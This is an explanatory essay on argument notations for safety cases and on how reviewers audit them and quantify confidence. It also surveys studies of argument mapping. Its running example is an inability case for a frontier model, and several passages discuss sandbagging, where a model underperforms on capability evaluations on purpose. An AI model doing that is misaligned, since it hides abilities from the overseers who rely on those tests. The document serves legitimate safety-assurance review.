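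The argument element is optional in basic CAE. Adelard considers including it good practice but lets authors connect a claim directly to its support when the approach is simple or the audience knows it well. This is reasonable for routine engineering, but in an AI safety case, few connections between a test score and a claim about real deployment are routine. Reviewers most need to see the argument where the author omitted it because it seemed obvious.

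The missing part is the warrant, the reason the support is enough. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) explains Toulmin's idea with the example of someone who hears a knock at the door and concludes that a friend has very likely arrived. The knock alone doesn't justify this, since anybody could be knocking. The warrant is that the friend was due at that time.

Robin Bloomfield, of Adelard and City, University of London, and the computer scientist John Rushby designed a stricter form of CAE that makes authors write this down. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, use an example about software testing. Three subclaims support the claim that a test process is sound:

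- The method for judging the test results is sound.
- The test procedure is sound.
- The tested software is the software that people will use.

These seem sufficient, but the conclusion follows only if nothing else could make the process unsound. Bloomfield and Rushby add this condition as a "side claim", which needs its own evidence, much as a list of hazards does. The side claim is the warrant, written as a statement that a reviewer can dispute.

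Assurance 2.0 uses side claims to make argument steps deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if everything below it is true. In ordinary practice many steps are inductive, where the support makes the parent claim likely but doesn't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want reasoning to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", because a gap in an inductive step is easy to miss. During early work an author can fill a gap with a side claim that reads "something missing here". The step is then formally complete, but everyone can see that it isn't finished because the side claim has no evidence under it.

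Assurance 2.0 also restricts the kinds of step to five, called CAE Blocks:

- Decomposition splits a claim about a whole into claims about its parts.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing or property with a claim about another that can stand in for it.
- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, for example by giving a threshold for "severe".
- Calculation works out a value in the claim from values in the subclaims.
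- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to the evidence for it.

Each block comes with typical side claims. For example, an author who decomposes a claim has to show that the list of parts is complete, and one who substitutes a proxy has to show that the proxy is good enough. This leaves the author with fewer choices to make, and the reviewer knows which question to ask at each step.

The third addition is the reusable theory. Authors often work out a small theory within a case, such as what makes a test campaign sound, and then do it again in the next case. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend developing such theories separately, so that experts can review them once and many cases can use them. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes them as templates that an author fills in to produce part of a case. A theory of when low test scores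 show that a model lacks an ability would be especially valuable, since nearly every inability argument needs one, but a mistake in it would spread to every case that used it.

### The DeepMind argument in CAE

Here is the same argument with Assurance 2.0's steps and side claims. The numbers are those of the original claims.

- Claim C1: Model X, in deployment Y, could not cause severe harm even if misaligned.
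  - Argument: substitution. Replace "could not cause severe harm" with "lacks an ability that severe harm requires". (Added)
  - Side claim C1.1: Severe harm would take both stealth and situational awareness.
    - Support as under G2 in the GSN version.
  - Claim C1.2: The model lacks one or the other.
    - Argument: either branch would be enough. (Added; none of the five blocks fits)
    - Claim C1.2.1: The model lacks top human-level stealth.
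      - Argument: substitution. Use performance on proxy tasks in place of stealth itself. (Added)
      - Side claim: The tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming would take.
      - Side claim: The model was trying to do well. (Added)
      - Side claim: The results carry over to deployment Y. (Added)
      - Claim: The model does worse than humans on the tasks.
        - Argument: evidence incorporation. The reports are accurate and cover the tasks in question. (Added)
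        - Evidence: results of the five stealth evaluations.
    - Claim C1.2.2: The model lacks sufficient situational awareness.
      - The same structure, with the eleven awareness evaluations.

C1.1 has a different role from C1.2. It is the warrant for moving from harm to abilities, and it contains no information about what this model can do. The original numbering hides this difference by giving the two claims equal rank.

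The sandbagging problem also takes a different form here. In the GSN map, it was a challenge that a reviewer might not think of. Here, the author has to claim that the model was trying, because otherwise the step from low scores to low ability isn't deductive. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends rebutting defeaters in a related way, by adding a subclaim that denies the defeater and then supporting it.

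This helps an auditor, but a side claim is much easier to write than to support. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems weaken the deductive basis of safety arguments, because developers discover a model's abilities only after training and often have no fixed standard to test against. Much of the argument then has to be statistical or rely on comparison with an existing system. If so, insisting on deductive steps mostly moves the uncertainty into side claims. That is still worthwhile, because a reviewer can ask for evidence for a stated claim such as "the model was trying", but not for an unstated assumption. However, a deductive structure doesn't show that the conclusion is certain.

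### Why "either of two" is a problem

The step under C1.2 doesn't fit because CAE, as Bloomfield and Rushby use it, joins subclaims and side claims with "and". Similarly, SCSC says that a GSN goal with two separate strategies under it requires both lines of argument. GSN has a "choice" symbol for cases such as "one of three", but it belongs in reusable patterns, and the author has to choose before delivering the final argument.

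"Either of two" branches risk being misread, and there is also a logical reason to avoid them. If DeepMind's stealth branch is sound, it establishes C1.2 and the awareness branch is unnecessary. If neither branch is sound enough to stand alone, DeepMind is relying on the two not failing together, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. An "or" lets the author leave open which case applies, and this is a serious gap because sandbagging is possible.

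One solution is to make the stronger branch the main argument and the other a backup, with an explicit side claim that the same fault is unlikely to affect both. This would keep the benefit of two lines of defence and show the reviewer what that benefit depends on.

The word "or" inside a claim is harmless. Suppose DeepMind had given the model a task that required both stealth and awareness at once, and the model had failed despite trying. This result would directly support the claim that the model lacks stealth or awareness, without showing which, so the map would need only one branch.

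### Eliminative argumentation

In eliminative argumentation, a notation from John Goodenough and colleagues, the author lists reasons for doubting a claim and tries to remove them one at a time. Each doubt removed increases confidence in the claim. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) gives the notation's five components: claims, evidence, inference rules, defeaters, and "argument terminators", which mark where a line of doubt ends. Besides rebutting and undercutting defeaters, the notation has "undermining" defeaters, which give a reason to think the evidence itself is unreliable. For the stealth tests, one such reason would be that the scoring program recorded the model's successes as failures.

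The author responds to each defeater with evidence or further argument, which may have defeaters of its own. Assurance 2.0 adopts the same emphasis on doubt, but the author first builds a positive argument and then searches for defeaters.

These labels mean different things in different notations. Bloomfield and Rushby count inadequate evidence as undercutting. SCSC's guidance on the dialectic extension calls a challenge from a goal a rebuttal and a challenge from a solution undercutting, even when the solution directly contradicts a claim. Reviewers should therefore state what each objection targets.

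Goodenough and colleagues summarise progress as the number of resolved defeaters out of the total, but the list of defeaters is more useful to an auditor than this score. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) stresses that the score is a count, so "three out of four" doesn't mean a 75% probability that the claim is true. The count also depends on how hard the author looked, since somebody who lists two easy defeaters and resolves both gets a perfect score. Defeaters also differ in importance. In a worked example with hypothetical numbers, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) finds that refuting one defeater raises confidence in the parent claim by 0.08 and refuting another by only 0.03.

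### SACM

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a standard data format for assurance cases from the Object Management Group, an industry standards body. It exists partly because GSN programs stored maps in incompatible ways. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) shows how to convert GSN and CAE maps into SACM. The format can also hold a controlled vocabulary, counter-arguments and links from each evidence node to the actual file. Software can then find the claims that depend on a changed report and check the form of an argument, for example by rejecting a GSN strategy that connects directly to a solution. Wei and colleagues recommend SACM over GSN and CAE for this kind of work, though they were among its main contributors.

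### The four formats compared

The CAE column includes the additions from Assurance 2.0. Basic CAE has no side claims and no standard way to show defeaters.

| | IBIS | Kialo | GSN | CAE with Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint premises | Not shown; each argument stands alone | Not shown; each pro stands alone | All support under a goal counts as one inference | An argument step joins subclaims and side claims |
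| Evidence | An ordinary argument; some programs add reference nodes | A link inside a claim | A solution, which refers to a document | An evidence node, with a step explaining why it is enough |
| Open questions | An issue, the basic element of the map | A discussion tab beside each claim | No question element; the "undeveloped" mark shows missing support | No question element; a "something missing here" side claim shows a gap |
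| Counter-arguments | An objection to a position, or in some versions to an argument | A con under a claim | A challenge to any element or arrow, since 2021 | A defeater of a claim, an argument or evidence |
| What software can check | Very little in Compendium, which allows any link | Claim length | Forbidden links, loops, goals with no support | Missing steps and unsupported side claims; more if the author translates claims into formal logic |

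## How a reviewer works through a map

GSN and CAE show a reviewer the claims, reasons and evidence of a safety case, but not the order in which to check them. In 2007 Tim Kelly proposed a four-stage review followed by an audit of the evidence. SCSC reproduces the four stages in the GSN standard.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What software can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
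| 1. Understand the argument | The map and any text that comes with it | A list of the main claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence | Whether each link is one that the notation allows | Whether the words in each box suit its shape |
| 2. Check its form | The argument as the reviewer now understands it | A list of structural errors | Loops, claims with no support, disconnected fragments | Whether a gap is acceptable this early in the project |
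| 3. Check that it says enough | An argument with no structural errors | Requests for missing explanations and definitions | Whether a goal has any context or strategy at all | Whether a reader can tell what each claim means and why its support should be enough |
| 4. Criticise and try to defeat it | A clear argument, plus the reviewer's own knowledge | Specific defeaters | Very little, beyond keeping track of open defeaters | Whether the support is enough |

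Each stage takes more effort and more knowledge of the system than the one before. SCSC advises reviewers to consider stopping when a stage goes badly, because the problems will carry over into later stages. An argument can look weak at the fourth stage simply because it wasn't clear enough to pass the third.

### The stages on one branch

The stealth branch of DeepMind's argument is short enough to follow through every stage of a review. In the GSN version, goal G8 is the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth. Strategy S2 is to support G8 with proxy tasks, which requires two more goals. G9 is that the model does worse than humans on these tasks, and G10 is that the tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming would require.

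The first stage is quick because the map already separates claims from evidence. The reviewer mainly checks that the author has used the notation properly. S2 passes because it describes an approach and doesn't contain a hidden claim.

At the second stage, a program would find no loops and one gap, G10, which has no support. The "undeveloped" mark on G10 is fine in an early draft, but in a case for releasing a model it would be a good reason to send the map back.

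The reviewer finds more problems in the third stage. S2 gives no reason why a low score should mean low ability. "Does worse than humans" could mean worse on average or worse on each of the five evaluations, and a model that is worse on average might still match the best people at hiding its traces. The reviewer would also ask which version of the model the testers used, what tools it had, and how hard they tried to get its best performance.

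At the fourth stage, SCSC lists six things that affect whether the support is enough:

- Coverage: do the five evaluations include every kind of stealth that matters, or only the kinds that are easy to test?
- Dependency: could one fault spoil all five results? Sandbagging could.
- Definition: is the claim too narrow or too broad? SCSC's example of a claim that is too narrow is "The system is safe on Tuesdays".
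- Directness: does the evidence address the claim itself? Proxy tasks do so only indirectly.
- Relevance: does the evidence concern this system? Results from an earlier version of the model might not.
- Robustness: how far below human level did the model score? A small gap leaves little room for error.

Dependency and directness look like the most serious problems for this branch. SCSC recommends that reviewers name the specific fault in their feedback, because "lack of coverage" is more useful to an author than "insufficient argument".

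The reviewer then checks that the five reports exist and that their contents support G9. SCSC also suggests asking who produced and reviewed each report and how many mistakes it contains, since every mistake is a reason to trust the rest less. The hardest part is thinking of facts that the case leaves out, which depends on how well the reviewer knows the field.

SCSC asks reviewers to use some judgement when undercutting, because a determined reviewer can find an exception to almost any inference that is less than certain. In its example, the fact that a vehicle is travelling at 80 mph implies that its driver is breaking the speed limit, unless the road is private.

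### The life of a defeater

The reviewer has to write each defeater down clearly enough for the developer to answer it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, complain that several defeaters in the literature basically say "Unless it doesn't work." From a survey of 46 papers they derived 16 criteria for a useful record, and turned these into a standard card. A card for the sandbagging objection might read:

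- Status: open. Version: 1.
- What: strategy S2 may fail because the model scored low on purpose.
- Why: S2 treats a low score as a sign of low ability. The severity is high, because the awareness branch has the same weakness.
- Who: an outside reviewer who has run capability tests on language models.
- When: whenever the model can tell that it is in a test.
- Where: all five stealth evaluations and all eleven awareness evaluations.
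- How: blank until the developer answers.

The card names the element it challenges, so the map needs only an arrow and the card's number. Gohar and colleagues keep the details off the map because including them quickly makes it unreadable. The "who" field also covers software, which matters now that language models write some defeaters.

The developer answers under "how" and can change the system, restrict its use or change the argument, for example by adding independent evidence. The card then has entries for how reliable this answer is, where it doesn't apply and what risk remains.

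If the answer resolves the doubt, the status changes to "mitigated". If some doubt remains and everyone accepts it, the status is "residual". In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) allow only minor doubts to remain, and only if there are few enough of them. In their example, ten warnings from a code analyser might be acceptable, but not a hundred. A doubt about sandbagging would be hard to class as minor, so it probably couldn't be left as residual.

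The card has no field for who may close a doubt. The reviewer who raised it is the sensible choice, since the developer has a stake in the answer. The card also has no obvious status for a doubt that turned out to be mistaken, although Gohar and colleagues want teams to keep rejected challenges, with the reasons, so the next auditor can see what somebody has already considered.

One of the two worked examples is about a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety case assumed that more sensors meant more reliability. The card records that when the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them makes shared errors worse. The example also shows how a card and a map can become inconsistent. The challenged claim is G1.2 in the accompanying text but C3.2 on the card, where the wording is also slightly different. Software that copied the claim from the map to the card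 would prevent this.

Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested the cards with users. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many easy doubts and leaves out the serious ones. Having every card closed is therefore weak evidence of a thorough review, unless people outside the team wrote some of the cards.

### Weighing one piece of evidence

Some reviewers want to put numbers on the doubts that remain. They begin with the evidence at the bottom of the map. The ratio from the first section, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, shows how far a result should move a reviewer who already has some opinion:

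odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a reviewer starts undecided about whether the model lacks stealth, with odds of 1. In the invented example from the first section, a low score has a ratio of 9 if stealthy models rarely score low, which raises the odds to 9, or 90% confidence. If stealthy models often hide their ability, the ratio is 1.5 and confidence rises only to 60%.

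When several results are independent, the reviewer multiplies their ratios. Five low scores with a ratio of 1.5 each give 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which corresponds to 88% confidence. But if a stealthy model that hides its ability on one evaluation hides it on all of them, the five scores together have a ratio of at most 1.5, and confidence stays at 60% or below. This is the dependency problem from the fourth review stage.

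Bloomfield and Rushby give a longer example about software testing, with inputs they admit are made up. Correct software passes the tests 98.53% of the time and incorrect software passes 33.07% of the time, so a pass is only about 3 times as likely if the software is correct. After a pass, confidence that the software is correct is 99.49%, but this is high mostly because their inputs imply about 98.5% confidence before anyone runs a test.

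The weak point in the example is the test oracle, which decides whether each output is right. With a specification that is easy to test against, incorrect software passes only 13.33% of the time and the ratio rises to about 7.5. Confidence after a pass rises only from 99.49% to 99.85%, so a reviewer who looked only at the final confidence would hardly notice that the test had become much better.

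### Carrying confidence up the map

*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes confidence as "absence of doubt". The reviewer then has to work out how doubts about the lower claims add up to doubt about the claim above them.

Suppose a claim rests on ten others that must all hold, and a reviewer has 5% doubt about each. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the top claim is:

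0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So ten claims that each look solid support a conclusion that is only a little more likely than not. If the reviewer doesn't know how the doubts are related, the answer is a range. Imagine 100 equally likely ways the world could be, with each claim false in five of them:

- If no two claims are ever false together, at least one is false in 50 of the 100, and confidence is 0.50.
- If all ten are false in the same five, confidence is 0.95.

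Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. Safety engineers call the calculation of the lower bound the "sum of doubts" because it subtracts the total doubt from 1.

Shared faults raise confidence in this example because every claim has to hold, and when failures coincide, there are fewer situations in which at least one claim fails. Shared faults lower confidence when one line of evidence is supposed to back up another. A reviewer therefore has to know whether the claims must all hold or are meant to back each other up before judging the effect of a shared fault.

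Even a small map requires high confidence in each component. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calculates confidence in a seven-component fragment of a cyber misuse case in two ways, by multiplying the confidence in each component and by adding up the doubts. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reviewer would need 99.3% confidence in each component. According to the paper, this will probably be very hard to reach where the components are judgements about future events.

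Another fragment from the same paper supports the claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI system offline within a week. The claim depends on detecting a new kind of attack (48% confidence), revising the safety case in time (81%) and then removing the system (56%). Adding the doubts leaves zero confidence, while multiplying the confidences gives 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that multiplying is exactly right here, because each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

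They used to recommend these two methods generally, but have stopped, because confidence in the top claim always came out very low whatever the argument looked like. They now choose a formula according to how the lower claims support the upper one. For three claims with confidence of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, their formulas give:

| How the three claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
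|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how the doubts are related | 1 − sum of doubts (worst case) | 0.55 |
| All must hold, and the doubts are independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each covers a separate and equally important part of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, and the doubts overlap completely | Highest of the three | 0.90 |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, and the doubts are independent | 1 − product of doubts | 0.997 |

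The drawing could be the same in all five cases, so a map that shows a confidence figure should also show which formula produced it and why that formula is appropriate.

The average seems right if only one of the three situations will ever arise and nobody knows which. All three will probably arise for a widely used AI model, in which case all three claims have to hold.

The newer method can also give odd results. Bloomfield and Rushby combine 95% confidence from testing with 90% from a separate kind of analysis, and get 99.5%. They then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the testing and the analysis are independent, and get 89.5%. This can't be right, because it is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and the tests are just as good even if the analysis adds nothing.

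Other methods are meant to separate doubt from ignorance. A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. In subjective logic, a reviewer divides each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Balanced evidence is then (0.5, 0.5, 0) and no evidence is (0, 0, 1). *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses this to show how lower confidence in one assumption reduces confidence in the top goal. But the distinction is easy to lose. The paper labels one of its test cases "Full Uncertainty" but enters it as total disbelief.

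### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Researchers have proposed many methods for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), and published a journal version in 2017. They slightly changed each method's own worked example and checked whether the result was still plausible. They found counterexamples for nine methods. They could not test the other three, which had no example they could reproduce or reasonably adapt.

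In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards, and there is good evidence that the developer has dealt with all of them. The method gives the safety claim a score of 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then replace the evidence for one hazard with evidence that is almost certainly inadequate. Because the evidence for the other 20 is still good, the score falls only to 0.765, and the method still accepts the argument.

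They next combine 19 of the well-supported hazards into one. The system and the evidence stay the same, but the score drops from 0.765 to 0.079 and the method rejects the argument. The author largely chooses how finely to divide hazards, so a developer could get a better score by redrawing the map.

Another method calculates confidence that the system is safe by combining confidence that the developer has eliminated the known hazards with confidence that the list of hazards is complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the second figure from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system is safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

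Only two of the methods had any empirical support. An experiment with 31 master's students supported one, and a survey of 21 safety experts, who gave their opinions after a presentation, supported the other. Graydon and Holloway conclude that, without much better evidence, nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether a critical system goes into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after reviewers have dealt with the defeaters and judged the argument sound. A reviewer would already have rejected the claim about the badly supported hazard, so the average couldn't obscure it. This is a fair answer to the first counterexample, but the protection comes from the earlier review. The average can still obscure a weak claim, since nineteen claims at 95% and one at 5% come out at about 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby also don't test whether their figures are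 accurate in practice, which was Graydon and Holloway's main complaint.

### Words or numbers

One argument for qualitative judgement is that nobody has reliable numbers to put in, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found. A calculated figure can also look more trustworthy than the guesses behind it. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers were seriously worried about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were much too low. Many practitioners are also wary of numerical scores. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* found scepticism that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number".

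A reader also can't tell whether a result of 80% confidence is a pass because, as Graydon and Holloway point out, few of the methods specify how much confidence is enough. The aviation and car industries have standards that set the amount of rigour for each level of risk, but frontier AI does not.

People can interpret verbal confidence ratings differently, as they did with the "fair chance" of success given to the Bay of Pigs invasion, an example Bloomfield and Rushby mention. Verbal ratings also can't show that a conclusion resting on ten claims, each with "high" confidence, may have only 60% confidence itself. Using numbers forces a reviewer to ask how the claims depend on each other. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that credible numbers were very difficult to get, but suggests that trying to get them improved the safety case.

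Numbers are probably more useful for finding weak points, which a reviewer can do by changing one input at a time and seeing whether confidence in the conclusion changes. A single confidence figure is a poor basis for deciding whether a safety case passes. If a reviewer does report overall confidence, giving a range such as 0.50 to 0.95 is more honest than giving 0.60, unless there is a good argument that the inputs are independent.

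For severe harms there is one more calculation worth doing, which Bloomfield and Rushby take from nuclear safety. It combines the risk if the argument is right with the risk if it is wrong:

total risk = (confidence × risk if right) + (doubt × risk if wrong)

Suppose a safety case puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. The reviewer is 95% confident in the argument, and thinks the risk would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. The total risk is then about 51 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Even if the developer reduced its estimate to one in a billion, the total would still be about 50 in a million.

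## Whether argument maps improve reasoning

Most experiments on argument maps come from university courses, where researchers wanted to know whether students who learn to draw maps become better at reasoning. An auditor needs to know something else: whether a map makes it easier to find what is wrong with somebody else's argument. Discussions of this research often run three possible effects together:

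- Learning: months of practice at building maps make a person better at reasoning, even when there is no map.
- Building: drawing a map of one argument helps a person to deal with that argument.
- Reading: a map that somebody else drew helps a person to understand or criticise the argument.

A safety case reviewer usually reads an argument map, and also builds one if they have to reconstruct the argument from scattered documents. But most of the evidence on argument maps is about learning, the use least relevant to a review.

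### Courses that teach mapping

Much of this research began at the University of Melbourne in the late 1990s. As van Gelder (2015) explains in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, the Reason! project there replaced ordinary critical thinking lessons with a lot of mapping practice, using a program called Reason!Able. Students typically read a short text and mapped its argument. They took the 34-question, multiple-choice California Critical Thinking Skills Test (CCTST) at the start and end of the course, and their scores rose by around 20%.

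To compare gains on different tests, researchers divide the average gain by the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how spread out they are. For example, a gain of 2.02 questions on a test with a standard deviation of 4.45 is 0.45 standard deviations. The Melbourne gain was about 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move an average student past roughly 80% of the original class.

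Álvarez Ortiz (2007), in *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?*, combined 119 findings from 52 studies of undergraduates, giving more weight to larger samples. The gains are for one semester, in standard deviations:

| Kind of course | Findings | Average gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside philosophy, no critical thinking instruction | 55 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.17 |
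| Outside philosophy, some critical thinking instruction | 27 | 0.26 | 0.09 to 0.43 |
| Outside philosophy, dedicated critical thinking course | 5 | 0.40 | 0.08 to 0.71 |
| Philosophy, no critical thinking instruction | 6 | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.39 |
| Critical thinking in a philosophy department, no mapping | 16 | 0.34 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Critical thinking in a philosophy department, with mapping | 10 | 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
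| Critical thinking in a philosophy department, with lots of mapping | 7 | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

In philosophy departments, students in critical thinking courses with mapping gained about twice as much as students in courses without it. The last two rows are only weak evidence that more mapping produces a larger gain, because their intervals overlap and they apparently share findings. The seven findings in the last row seem to be among the ten in the row above, since the other rows already add up to 119.

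By 2015 van Gelder had results from 26 studies of mapping courses, many of them unpublished. Students gained about 0.7 standard deviations on average, and 0.85 in the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity. A semester at university normally produces a gain of about 0.11, so about 0.6 of the average gain is due to the course. Students in critical thinking courses of all kinds gain about 0.34, so the advantage of mapping over other courses is probably less than 0.4.

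These subtractions are only a rough guide, since the figures come from different students, teachers and tests. Van Gelder acknowledged that nobody had run a large trial that randomly assigned students to a course with maps or a similar course without them. The two summaries also aren't independent, because van Gelder supervised Álvarez Ortiz's thesis and his team had already collected a considerable part of the data.

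### Teachers, practice and feedback

An enthusiastic teacher could explain some of the gains. Van Gelder had created the Melbourne method, the software and the course materials, and had been the only lecturer. Charles Twardy, at Monash University, suspected that this accounted for most of the effect. In the test described in his paper *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (2004), Twardy, a fairly inexperienced teacher from outside the project, took over the lectures for about 135 students. The gain was 0.72, or 90% of the earlier average of about 0.8.

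This is fairly good evidence that the method can work without its founder in charge. The test was incomplete, because van Gelder still taught two of the nine tutorial groups and the materials were his. Twardy also concedes that there was no proper control group, only other classes that differed in teacher, content, size and motivation.

The effects of practice and feedback are harder to separate from the effect of the map. Monash University's *The Monash Critical Thinking Study* (2006) reports a comparison of tutorial methods in a first-year course in 2004 and 2005. The lectures stayed more or less the same, while the tutorials used a different method each semester. Students took the CCTST and, in most semesters, a second test, the Graduate Skills Assessment (GSA).

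| Method used in tutorials | Students | Gain on CCTST | Gain on GSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping with automatic feedback | 43 | 0.45 | No data |
| Standard course | 65 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Mapping with Reason!Able | 41 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Exercises in open-minded thinking | 49 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Students who used mapping improved noticeably more than those in the standard course only when the program marked each step right or wrong as they worked. Students who used Reason!Able, which gave no such feedback, improved about as much as those in the standard course on one test and less on the other. The groups were small, so any of these differences could be due to chance.

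The Monash results nevertheless make it hard to attribute the gains to the map alone, because students at Melbourne used the same program and gained about 0.8. The two groups probably practiced a similar amount, since Monash students mapped arguments for an hour in their weekly tutorials and Melbourne students averaged about ten hours over the semester. The quality of the feedback, the Melbourne students' work in pairs, or differences between the students may explain more of the gap.

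In 2006 Monash tried peer instruction, in which students answer a multiple-choice question during the lecture, try to convince a neighbour, and then answer again. These students gained 0.40 on the CCTST without special mapping exercises, nearly as much as the class that had mapping with automatic feedback. Twardy mentions a similar pattern in a survey of 62 introductory physics courses, where students gained 2.18 standard deviations with interactive teaching and 0.88 with traditional teaching. Mapping courses are usually interactive too, so some of their gains may come from the interaction rather than the diagrams.

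### The Princeton seminar

A study at Princeton University deals better with two other worries, that the students were unusually keen and that the test was poor. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) compared 105 first-year students who took a 12-week mapping seminar with 56 who did not. Their test was the logical reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam.

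Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end of the semester than at the start, while the control group answered 0.5 more. Cullen and colleagues report an effect size of 0.71 for this difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04.

This figure is close to van Gelder's 0.7 but uses a different unit, the spread of the students' improvements. Dividing the difference of 2.1 questions by the spread of scores on the first test, which was 4.1, gives about 0.5. The seminar students had also started about 1.5 questions lower, so they had more room to improve. When Cullen and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, the difference fell to 1.5 questions, or just under 0.4 of the first-test spread, which is still a worthwhile improvement from one course.

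They also compared essays on the same topics, 15 by seminar students and 44 by students in an introductory philosophy lecture course. The grader didn't know who had written which. Seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher overall. The largest difference was in how well the writer understood the arguments (7.5 against 5.8 on a nine-point scale). Writing an essay is closer to an auditor's work than taking a multiple-choice test, but 15 essays is a small sample.

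Students who choose a reasoning course may be those who were about to improve anyway. Álvarez Ortiz raises this problem of self-selection about philosophy students, and testing them before and after the course can't rule it out. Cullen and colleagues did not assign students randomly in their Princeton study, but they recruited controls mainly from people who had shown interest in the seminar and had not got a place. The two groups had similar test scores and planned to major in similar subjects. This makes self-selection less likely to explain the whole difference.

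**The choice of test.** Twardy argues that the Melbourne course did not teach to the test, since CCTST questions ask what follows from a few stated facts, while the course exercises ask students to map a passage. This seems right, but the CCTST has other problems. Cullen and colleagues point out that its questions don't measure one skill consistently and that its two versions share some items. They also cite studies, described in a 2013 report to the US intelligence research agency IARPA, in which students took both the CCTST and the LSAT, and their gains on the LSAT were a third as large. If the average gain of 0.7 in van Gelder's summary shrank by the same proportion, it would be a little over 0.2.

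Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the design of their Princeton study can't show how much of the improvement came from visualisation and how much from the teaching. They designed the seminar so that students would practise for at least ten hours a week. Each class had 15 students and three instructors, and every student got detailed written feedback every week. The controls had no training in argument analysis, with or without diagrams.

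A fairer comparison would give another group equally intensive training without maps. *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2011) came closer to this by comparing students trained to map arguments with students trained to write hierarchical outlines and a control group. But the three groups had only 81 students in total, too few to detect anything but a large difference between maps and outlines. *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2012) compared an eight-week online mapping course with no instruction. That design can show whether the course works, but any advantage might come from eight weeks of teaching rather than from the maps.

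A demanding course built around argument mapping probably improves students' reasoning, but it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the maps. The evidence may be good enough for an organisation that wants to train safety reviewers to try such a course. It is little help in deciding whether a developer should submit its safety case as a map, because the reviewers may never have had the training.

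### Building a map of one argument

There is much less evidence on whether mapping a single argument helps somebody to judge it. The most relevant experiment is the last of three in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013). First-year psychology students studied an argument by summarising it, outlining it or turning it into a map, and then took a memory test. Dwyer and colleagues conclude that building a map improves immediate recall, but a reviewer can remember an argument accurately and still miss its flaws.

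Some of the benefit of argument mapping may come from paying closer attention. *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning* reports anecdotally that students engage more with a task when they can move the parts of an argument around on a screen. A reviewer might get this benefit from any method that requires working through the argument slowly.

Mapping also makes it possible to apply some simple checks. Twardy describes two rules that the Melbourne course used, both devised by Neil Thomason:

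- The Rabbit Rule: every meaningful term in the conclusion must also appear in each separate reason for it. You can't conclude something about rabbits if you haven't been talking about rabbits.
- Holding Hands: every meaningful term in a premise must also appear in the conclusion or in another premise of the same reason.

A reviewer could try the rules on DeepMind's inability argument. One claim is that the model lacks top human-level stealth because it does worse than humans on proxy tasks. "Top human-level" appears in the conclusion but not in the support, so the argument must have a hidden premise about how the humans in the comparison relate to the best humans. A reviewer applying the rules would also notice the shift from "basic" to "sufficient" awareness. Both checks could be done in a few minutes without knowing much about language models.

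The rules only compare words, so they can't show that a premise is true or that it supports the conclusion. They would not reveal sandbagging, for example, because the terms in the argument can be consistent even when the model underperforms on purpose.

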